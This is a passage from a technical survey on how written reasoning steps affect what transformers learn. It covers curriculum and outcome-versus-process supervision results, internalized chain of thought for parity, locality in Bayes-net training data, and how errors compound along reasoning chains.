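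Ran-Milo and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on systems of arithmetic equations, where a problem's complexity reflects how much reasoning the answer requires. They used an existing language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and a transformer trained from scratch on worked solutions to simpler problems. The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems.

| Starting model | Test complexity | Trained only at that complexity | Trained on all complexities up to it | Trained only on lower complexities |
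|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% (1 to 10) |
| Trained on simpler worked solutions | 20 | 43.2% | 84.8% | 78.7% (1 to 17) |

Easy problems helped even when the researchers kept the number of complexity levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget the same. Training only on very easy problems did not work. Both models had already been exposed to written reasoning, so the experiments are evidence about which questions to use in reinforcement learning, not about how models learn to write steps from scratch.

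Other theoretical work suggests that easy examples matter. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a transformer rewarded only for final answers can progress from short chains of operations to longer ones without anyone ordering the examples. If the training data skip too many lengths, progress stops for a long time and then resumes abruptly. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) finds in a minimal model that learning without a curriculum can be exponentially slow when rewards are rare.

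A model can fail to learn from answer rewards even when they contain enough information. In *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (2026), exact local updates to the model's choices fail on some problems that a simple random search solves without a curriculum.

### Scoring the answer and scoring every step

Outcome supervision gives each response a single score, while process supervision scores every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two for training models that judge solutions to maths problems, using between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Process supervision did significantly better at every amount of data, but it is expensive because people may have to check each step.

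Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, if the data cover the relevant choices well enough. Their learner has a fixed set of $N$ responses, each with a total score. It finds scores for the individual steps whose sums match the totals as closely as possible, then gives those scores to an algorithm designed for process supervision.

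Let $H$ be the number of steps, also called the horizon, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of candidate scoring rules. A policy is a rule for choosing steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned scores misjudge a policy's average total by at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which any choice in any situation is more likely under the policy than in the data.

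Totals are enough because different responses pass through the same situation, and their beginnings and endings combine in many ways. An overestimate at one step could cancel an underestimate at another in a single response. But if the errors before the shared situation varied from response to response, the errors after it could not cancel them every time, and some of the totals would be wrong.

This argument works best when many responses share the same situations. Suppose each response in the data is a series of 20 random yes/no choices, and the situation is just the number of choices made so far. Each choice appears in half of the data, so $C$ is 2. For a language model, the situation is normally the entire text so far. Any complete response then appears about once in a million random ones, so $C$ is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting their measure essentially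 reduces to coverage of whole responses, which can require exponentially many examples.

Their outcome-supervised data also include every step of every response and lack only a separate score for each step. Training end to end on just questions and answers provides much less information.

The equivalence can fail even statistically when a learner has to collect its own responses. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that needs polynomially many responses under a suitable coverage condition. They also construct a two-step problem of dimension $d$ in which a learner that sees only total scores needs exponentially many responses in $d$. If the learner sees a score for each step, about $d^2$ responses are enough for a given accuracy.

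None of these sample bounds limits the amount of computation needed. Jia and colleagues don't bound the time it takes to find scoring rules that fit the totals, or to find a good policy afterwards. In parity, for example, a set of examples that is sufficient in principle can still be hard to learn from.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two costs separately for a simple class of language models. An algorithm can draw responses from a model and pay to have some of them scored. The number of scored responses can be polynomial even if the base model, from which training starts, almost never writes a good response. But the number of responses drawn must be at least of order

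$$\min\Big\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\Big\}.$$

Here $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the largest factor by which the ideal model is more likely than the base model to write any response, $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model.

This coefficient helps explain why a few demonstrations are so valuable for parity. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is about $10^{15}$ if the base model finds a correct 50-bit chain only by chance, but about 100 if it has learned to write the correct chain 1% of the time. The lower bound is a worst-case result for a particular class of models, so these figures are only illustrative, but they agree with the experiments on rare long examples.

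### Moving the steps into the layers

In implicit chain of thought, the model learns from written steps but doesn't write them at test time. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) train a model to predict, from the question alone, the internal vectors of a teacher model that writes out the steps. They aim to save tokens, since even five-digit multiplication takes about seventy intermediate tokens in their format.

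*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) uses a simpler method called stepwise internalization. It starts training with complete chains and removes a few more tokens at each stage until only the question and answer remain. It sometimes removes more tokens than the schedule requires, which makes the next stage less abrupt.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues analyse a faster way to remove the written steps for subset parity. The steps form Kim and Suzuki's tree of two-bit parities. Each stage removes a whole level of the tree, so $k$ secret bits require $\log_2 k$ stages, compared with $k-1$ when removing one token at a time. The transformer has one layer for each level.

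Suppose 8 of 16 input bits are secret and their values are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The parities of the four pairs are 1, 0, 0, 1. Combining these in pairs gives 1, 1, and combining those gives the answer, 0. In the table, a dash is a padding token with no information.

| Stage | Tokens 17 to 20 | Tokens 21 and 22 | Token 23 | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 | 0 | Layer 1 computes the four pair parities |
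| 2 | – – – – | 1 1 | 0 | Layer 2 combines the results of layer 1 |
| 3 | – – – – | – – | 0 | Layer 3 combines the results of layer 2 |
| Test | – – – – | – – | – | Nothing; the model computes the answer in one pass |

At stage 2, the pair parities are no longer in the input, but layer 1 now computes them at the same positions, so layer 2 receives almost the same information as the written steps provided. Layer 2 has to find two relevant tokens, as layer 1 did at stage 1, and it can use the same correlations to find them. Stage 3 repeats this one level higher, so the model never has to learn the parity of all eight bits at once.

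Theorem 1 in the paper applies when the number of secret bits, $k$, is a power of two and proportional to $n$. Each stage uses slightly more than $n^2$ fresh examples and one gradient update, and the final error is exponentially small in a power of $n$. The total is therefore only about $\log_2 k$ times the number of examples in Kim and Suzuki's one-update result.

To keep the stages separate, the proof reuses the restricted attention and rounding from Kim and Suzuki's result for training without teacher forcing. Here the rounding also stops later stages from disturbing layers that are already trained. Huang and colleagues add fixed gates that let each layer change only the positions for its own level. This keeps the nearly constant output of untrained layers from obscuring the useful signal.

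These gates and masks reveal the shape of the tree but not which input bits are secret. The function that combines two bits is also fixed, as in Kim and Suzuki's model. The lower bound for training on answers alone again applies only to much larger samples. For the function in Huang and colleagues' experiment, the threshold is about $n^{20}$ examples or higher.

In the experiment, a simplified four-layer transformer learned the parity of 16 secret bits out of 30. Training had four stages, each with 500 updates on batches of 500 examples. The loss jumped whenever training removed another level of written steps, then quickly fell back almost to zero. By the end, the model reached 100% validation accuracy without any written steps. In every layer, attention concentrated on the two tokens that each position had to combine.

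*Chain Of Thought Compression* studies a format that shortens the sequence by replacing all the tokens of a level with a single latent token. For 8 secret bits out of 16, one vector replaces tokens 17 to 20. Huang and colleagues instead keep the sequence at full length and use the padding positions to calculate several parities in parallel.

### What disappears and what remains

The table compares the two theoretical methods for 16 secret bits out of 30, with the same number of examples in every batch.

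| | Written steps (Kim and Suzuki) | Internalized steps (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 4 |
| Batches of training examples | 1 | 4 |
| Labelled tokens, including the answer | 15 per example | 15, 7, 3 and 1 per example in successive batches |
| Tokens the model writes at test time, including the answer | 15 | 1 |
| Passes if the model writes one token at a time | 15 | 1 |

Internalization removes the need to generate intermediate tokens one after another, but training still requires labels. The four batches use 26 labelled tokens for every 15 in the single batch. In general, they use $2k - 2 - \log_2 k$ for every $k-1$ in the single batch, which is almost twice as many when $k$ is large. The saving therefore comes at inference, and it is greatest when a model answers many questions after training.

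Extra depth replaces the written steps in this construction. Parity doesn't strictly require the extra depth, as the one-layer model in *Learning through Internalization* shows. But if standard conjectures hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues in one pass at every length, so training can't move the steps of ever longer chains into the same few layers.

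The curriculum also relies on the tree to determine which steps to remove together. Huang and colleagues note that everyday reasoning has no such explicit hierarchy, and that using their method in a large language model would need another rule for dividing the steps into stages.

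## When do steps help in multi-step inference, and when do they fail?

Everyday inference seldom follows a fixed tree of steps, as a parity problem does. Finding the climate of France's capital, for example, means combining a fact about France with a fact about Paris, and the two usually come from different texts. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that steps help language models because each training text tends to cover a few closely related things, so many questions depend on facts that never appeared together in training.

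### Facts that never appear together

Suppose that $A$ influences $B$ and $B$ influences $C$, but no training text mentions both $A$ and $C$. If $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose $B$ has a probability of 0.9 when $A$ is true, and $C$ has a probability of 0.8 when $B$ is true and 0.2 when $B$ is false. If $A$ is true, the probability of $C$ is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. If the training examples never include $A$ and $C$ together, a model has no examples from which to learn to predict $C$ directly from $A$. But it can first write a value for $B$, then predict $C$ from that value. Averaged over many samples, these predictions come close to 0.74.

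Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables when the training data contain only neighbouring pairs (Theorem 3.1). Their ideal learner minimises its prediction loss plus a penalty that pulls every prediction towards a uniform guess. $A$ and $C$ never appear together in training, so only the penalty affects the direct prediction, which is 0.5. For neighbours, the learned probabilities mix the true probabilities with a uniform guess. If the true probabilities have 90% of the weight in each mixture, the estimate through $B$ is 0.69, which is 0.05 from the correct value. The direct prediction is 0.24 from it.

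The intermediate variable adds no data. An ideal learner that assumed $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$ could calculate 0.74 without writing anything down. Without that assumption, the pairs don't determine how $A$ and $C$ are related.

The experiments used Bayes nets, in which each variable depends directly on a few others. Every network had 100 yes/no variables and 100 links. The training data were a million strings per network, each listing variables and their values, such as "X17=0". To make a string, the researchers chose a central variable and everything within a random number of links, then left out each variable with 20% probability. They also kept 25 pairs of strongly related but unlinked variables from appearing in the same string. After training a 33-million-parameter transformer from scratch, they gave it the value of one variable from such a pair and compared its predicted probability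 for the other with the true probability.

Predictions improved when the model first generated the variables that connect the known variable to the one being predicted. They improved about as much when the model chose the intermediate variables itself, but generating irrelevant variables didn't help. These results average each prediction over ten samples. With only one or two samples, the extra randomness made the predictions worse than direct answers.

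How much intermediate steps helped depended on the training strings. They made little difference when the strings listed nearly all the variables. When the neighbourhoods came from a different network, the variables in a string had little influence on each other, so the model could not learn reliable steps to combine. Steps were also unnecessary for strongly related pairs that appeared together in training, because direct predictions were already nearly perfect.

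With local strings and intermediate variables, the model reached its best accuracy after about 200 million training tokens. Direct prediction needed about 650 million tokens of complete strings to match that accuracy, even though those strings included the tested pairs. With more training, direct prediction could exceed it.

This reduces the number of training tokens needed, but the comparison changes both the data and the way the model answers. The reduction also depends on counting tokens rather than strings. A complete string lists 100 variables, while the paper's sample local string lists 12. At that ratio, 650 million tokens of complete strings contain fewer strings than 200 million tokens of local ones.

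This kind of locality concerns which variables appear together across the training set, whereas the globality degree counts how many tokens of a single input a learner needs. Transformers can also connect separate facts without steps. Roy and Saparov's transformers inferred untrained connections directly when the graph was a grid, though they had difficulty with separate chains.

### How complete the written steps have to be

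Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, studied what happens when training examples leave out some of the steps. In one of their tasks, the model counts the routes along a row of positions using jumps of one, two or three places. Blocked positions have no routes, and each open position has as many routes as the three positions before it combined. The starting point, just before position 1, counts as one route.

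| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Routes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A complete chain gives every number in the bottom row, while an example without steps gives only the last one. The researchers trained six-layer transformers on rows of 20 and 40 positions and tested them on rows of 30. The second task was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, with training lists of 4 or 16 numbers and test lists of 10.

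| Task | Training examples | Accuracy at training lengths | Accuracy at the new length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting routes | Answers only | 83% | 21% |
| Counting routes | Complete steps | 100% | 81% |
| Increasing subsequence | Answers only | 97% | 14% |
| Increasing subsequence | Complete steps | 99.5% | 75% |

The scoring was stricter for models with steps, because it also checked intermediate results. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained on answers alone can take a shortcut by recognising which of the two training lengths a problem has and applying a rule that works only for that length. The new lengths lie between the training lengths, so the experiment doesn't test longer chains, which are often difficult even for models trained with steps.

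The researchers varied how complete the chains were by keeping each step with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. Accuracy at the new length rose with the share of steps kept. With 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, models trained on complete chains reached roughly 55% to 75%, while models with less complete supervision stayed below 40%.

These results are weaker evidence about the best size for a step. Removing steps at random also makes the format inconsistent, because different steps are missing from different examples. When Amiri and colleagues kept only every second or third running parity in every example, their models still learned the task.

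A simple formula in the paper describes the damage. If each missing step has a probability $1-\epsilon$ of coming out right, and $l$ steps are missing, the answer is right with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^l.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and five missing steps, the formula gives 59%. It assumes that errors are independent and that any wrong step makes the answer wrong. The second assumption makes the estimate too low for yes/no questions, where a faulty chain can still end in the right answer.

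The abstract also reports that training with steps matched answer-only training with "much less (even 80%) data", which probably means 80% less but could mean 80% as much. A single percentage is not very informative for new lengths, because the accuracy of answer-only models levelled off at a low value as the training set grew. No amount of answer-only data in the range tested matched the accuracy achieved with complete steps. The paper gives the largest answer-only training set as 100,000 examples in one place and 10 million in another.

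Wang and colleagues explain the better generalisation by overlap between chains. The first 30 steps for a row of 40 positions are exactly the steps for a row of 30. Let $P_{\text{cover}}$ be the share of possible test sequences that appear as the beginning of a longer training sequence. They derive the bound

$$D_{\text{steps}} \le (1 - P_{\text{cover}})\,D_{\text{answers}},$$

where $D$ measures the mismatch between training and test data. If half of the sequences were covered, steps would at least halve the mismatch.

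In practice the coverage is far smaller. There are about a billion ways to block or open 30 positions, so even 10 million training examples would cover less than 1% of them. The bound would then guarantee a reduction of less than 1%, which is too small to explain a rise in accuracy from 21% to 81%. A more likely explanation is that the models learned the rule for adding three earlier numbers, which is the same at every position and length.

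### Evidence from pretrained language models

Turning on reasoning in a trained language model, like prompting it, does not change its weights, so any improvement occurs at inference and does not show that the model needs fewer training examples.

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) explains gains at inference by a limit on how much information attention can carry reliably. Its simplified model divides the input into an earlier and a later part. The earlier part is processed without access to the later one, as in any model that reads from left to right, and can pass on only an $a$-bit summary and $b$ individually selected tokens. A problem is easy if the same values of $a$ and $b$ are enough for every input length and every place to divide the input.

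Looking up one entry in a list is easy because a single token is enough. Deciding whether most of $n$ bits are 1 is hard because the summary has to contain a count. About $\log_2 n$ bits are enough, or 8 bits for 200 inputs, but no fixed number of bits is enough for every length. Connectivity in directed graphs is also hard.

With written steps, 2 bits and 3 tokens are enough for any problem a computer can solve (Theorem 8). The proof writes out the computer's entire memory after every operation, so each new symbol depends on only a few earlier ones. The chain can be impractically long, since a machine that uses 200 memory cells for 1,000 operations would need about 200,000 symbols.

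Schnabel and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on 100 problems of each kind and size. Without reasoning, none did better than guessing on the hard problems at length 200. A chain of thought of about 250 words helped modestly on shorter inputs. The reasoning model o3 did extremely well and Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well, but both sometimes wrote more than 10,000 tokens. These two models had no word limit and had presumably also been trained to reason, so chain length alone may not explain their advantage.

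The bandwidth account explains parity poorly. Solving parity requires keeping only one bit at each point, the parity so far, so the theory classifies it as easy. But in the October 2026 tests by Altabaa and colleagues, language models that answered immediately failed on longer parity problems. The theory correctly predicted the outcome for only 8 of the 17 kinds of task in that comparison.

Those tests used five models, in versions from 2024 to 2026. Each prompt explained the task and included three solved examples without steps. With reasoning off, the models reliably succeeded only at checking a list for a single item, such as a 0 among the bits or a particular edge in a graph. They failed to find the majority bit in a long string, although small transformers trained specifically for that task had learned to do it.

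The researchers then retested GPT-5 with medium reasoning. This comparison is cleaner than the one with o3 because it uses the same model both times. With reasoning, GPT-5 failed at sizes up to 128 only on bracket matching, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three listed positions were all 1.

Some of these failures are weak evidence of poor reasoning. In the bracket task, the model had to list every legal next symbol after every part of the string, and Altabaa and colleagues think this unusual answer format probably caused the errors. The passing mark was also strict. Yes/no tasks required 95% accuracy, so seven mistakes in 128 questions were enough to fail. In binary addition, GPT-5 sometimes ran out of tokens, but excluding those responses did not change the result.

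Wen and colleagues also used already trained models when they compared attention patterns on GSM8K. They did not train matching models with and without worked solutions, so the comparison can't show that concentrated attention reduces the number of training examples needed.

Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring an effect on training. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small pretrained model, on problems about hidden linear relations. For example, given that there are 6 condors when there is 1 cheetah and 12 when there are 3, the model has to work out that the number of condors is 3 more than three times the number of cheetahs. Five cheetahs therefore mean 18 condors. In one version, the model trained on problems with two variables and one equation or four variables and three equations, and was tested on problems with three variables and two equations.

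Fine-tuning on answers alone gave 2% accuracy on the new problems, while fine-tuning on worked solutions gave 96%. The format of the solutions mattered almost as much. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 95% when the solutions restated the relevant variables and equations before using them, and 13% when they did not. These results show that steps can improve what a pretrained model learns from fine-tuning. They don't show how much steps reduce the number of examples needed, because the paper's scaling curves cover only the two tasks for transformers trained from scratch.

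### Steps that follow different rules

How much a chain of thought helps also depends on whether its steps repeat the same operation. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, study this for learning from examples in a prompt. They model reasoning as a Markov chain, in which the current state and a transition rule determine the probabilities of the next state. The learner counts how often each transition occurs in the examples and predicts the most frequent result. If the examples show the intermediate steps, it does this for each step in turn; otherwise, it does this only for the transition from the first state to the last.

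The number of examples it needs depends on the gap between the most likely result and its nearest competitor. For $T$ steps, $k$ states and a failure probability of $\delta$, the theorems give these estimates, up to constants:

| Examples in the prompt | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Answers only | $\dfrac{\log(k/\delta)}{\mu_{\min}\Delta_Q^2}$ |
| Steps with different rules | $\dfrac{\log(Tk/\delta)}{q_{\min}\Delta^2}$ |
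| Steps with one shared rule | $\left(\dfrac{1}{T\pi_{\min}\Delta_P^2\, r} + \dfrac{1}{T\pi_{\min}^2 r^2}\right)\log(k/\delta)$ |

$\Delta_Q$ is the smallest gap for the whole chain, while $\Delta$ and $\Delta_P$ are the smallest gaps for a single step. The probability of the rarest state is $\mu_{\min}$ at the start, $q_{\min}$ at any step and $\pi_{\min}$ in the long run. $r$ is 1 if the states start with their long-run probabilities, and smaller otherwise.

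As an example, take two equally common states and a rule that keeps the current state with probability 0.8. The gap for one step is 0.6. After two steps, the most likely state has a probability of 0.68, so the gap is 0.36, and after five steps it is only 0.08. To allow different rules, let some steps switch the state with probability 0.8 instead, which leaves the sizes of the gaps unchanged. For $\delta = 0.1$, with all constants set to 1, the formulas give:

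| Examples in the prompt | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 46 | 991 |
| Steps with different rules | 20 | 26 |
| Steps with one shared rule | 14 | 6 |

A shared rule helps because every example then contains $T$ observations of it. But most of the reduction in samples here comes from avoiding the small gap at the end of the chain, and intermediate steps avoid this gap even when the rules differ.

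With other rules, steps can be a disadvantage. One of the paper's examples uses the transition matrices

$$P^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P^{(1)}P^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.66 & 0.34 \\ 0.36 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest gap in a single step is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, but the smallest gap for the whole chain is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. Since the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, counting individual steps takes about twice as many examples as counting answers. This disadvantage comes from the fixed counting method, not from the extra information, because a learner with complete chains could ignore the steps and count the answers.

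Experiments with language models showed the predicted pattern. In one, models had to identify a city by its rank within a state that was also identified by rank, such as the second-largest city in the third-largest state. Steps improved accuracy more when both rankings used the same measure (population or area) than when they used different ones. When models added numbers with a fixed modulus, steps likewise helped more if every step added the same number. Steps usually still helped when the operations differed.

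These results count examples in a prompt, with the model's weights fixed, so they don't directly measure how much steps reduce the training needed. In a parallel result from learning theory, Joshi and colleagues found that using the same function for every token keeps the number of training examples from growing in proportion to the chain length. But steps can greatly reduce the training needed without sharing a rule. Each running parity adds a different secret bit, so the steps follow different rules in this sense, yet they still make parity learnable.

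### How errors grow along a chain

When a model reads its own steps, one mistake can lead it to answer a series of wrong questions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, illustrate their analysis with $7 \times 26$. The chain computes $7 \times 2$, then $10 \times 14$, then $7 \times 6$, and finally $140 + 42 = 182$. A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can do each step without having trained on a problem like $7 \times 26$.

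Let $f$ be the model and $g$ the correct answer to any question. $Q_f$ is the final question that the model reaches with its own answers, and $Q_g$ is the one it would reach with correct answers. For a loss $\ell$ that satisfies the triangle inequality, the average error of the chain is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(Q_f), f(Q_g))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(Q_g), g(Q_g))\big].$$

The first term is the error from reaching the wrong final question, and the second is the error from answering the right one incorrectly. Suppose the model calculates $7 \times 2$ as 15 and makes no other mistake. The next question becomes $10 \times 15$, and the final answer is $150 + 42 = 192$ instead of 182. The second term is zero, because the model would have added 140 and 42 correctly. The first term is 10, ten times the original mistake.

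Zhang and colleagues prove that this first term can be arbitrarily large even if the model's answer to every question is almost exactly right (Theorem 1). For example, if a number above 0.5 leads to one question and a number below 0.5 leads to an unrelated one, an error of 0.001 can change the rest of the chain. Ruling this out requires that small changes have limited effects on the model's answers, the next question and the loss.

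Let $\phi$, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ be the limits on these three effects, with $\delta$ now measuring how strongly earlier errors can change the next question. If the model's answer is never more than $d$ away from the correct one, the first term is at most

$$\frac{\lambda\phi\delta}{2}\,\alpha_K\,d$$

for a chain of $K$ steps (Theorem 2). When $\phi \ge 1$ or $\delta \le 1$, the amplification factor is

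$$\alpha_K = 1 + \phi\delta + (\phi\delta)^2 + \dots + (\phi\delta)^{K-2}.$$

The table gives the bound for absolute error ($\lambda = 2$) when $\phi = 1$ and the largest error on any one question is $d = 0.01$.

| Effect of the next question on an error | $\delta$ | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
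| Doubles it | 2 | 10.2 | 10,486 |

Errors can grow even when the product $\phi\delta$ is below 1, because a new question can depend directly on an earlier question as well as on the model's answers. With $\phi = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1.5$, the product is 0.75, but an error in a question's wording can grow by half at each step if it doesn't pass through the answers, which would reduce it. After 10 steps, the paper's formula for this case gives an amplification factor of about 30, while the simple sum gives less than 4.

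Some chains reach the bound exactly, so it cannot be improved without further assumptions. But the bound describes the worst case, and typical chains may do much better. The analysis also assumes that the rule for forming new questions is already known, while a model trained on worked solutions has to learn that rule along with the answers.

For tasks with discrete tokens, the frequency of errors is a more useful measure than their size. Suppose a model has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a running parity. Each mistake flips all later parities until another mistake flips them back, so after 50 steps the answer is right about 68% of the time. For 95% accuracy, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.1%. Li's optimal learner can achieve this without needing more examples for longer chains, but there is no such guarantee for ordinary gradient training.
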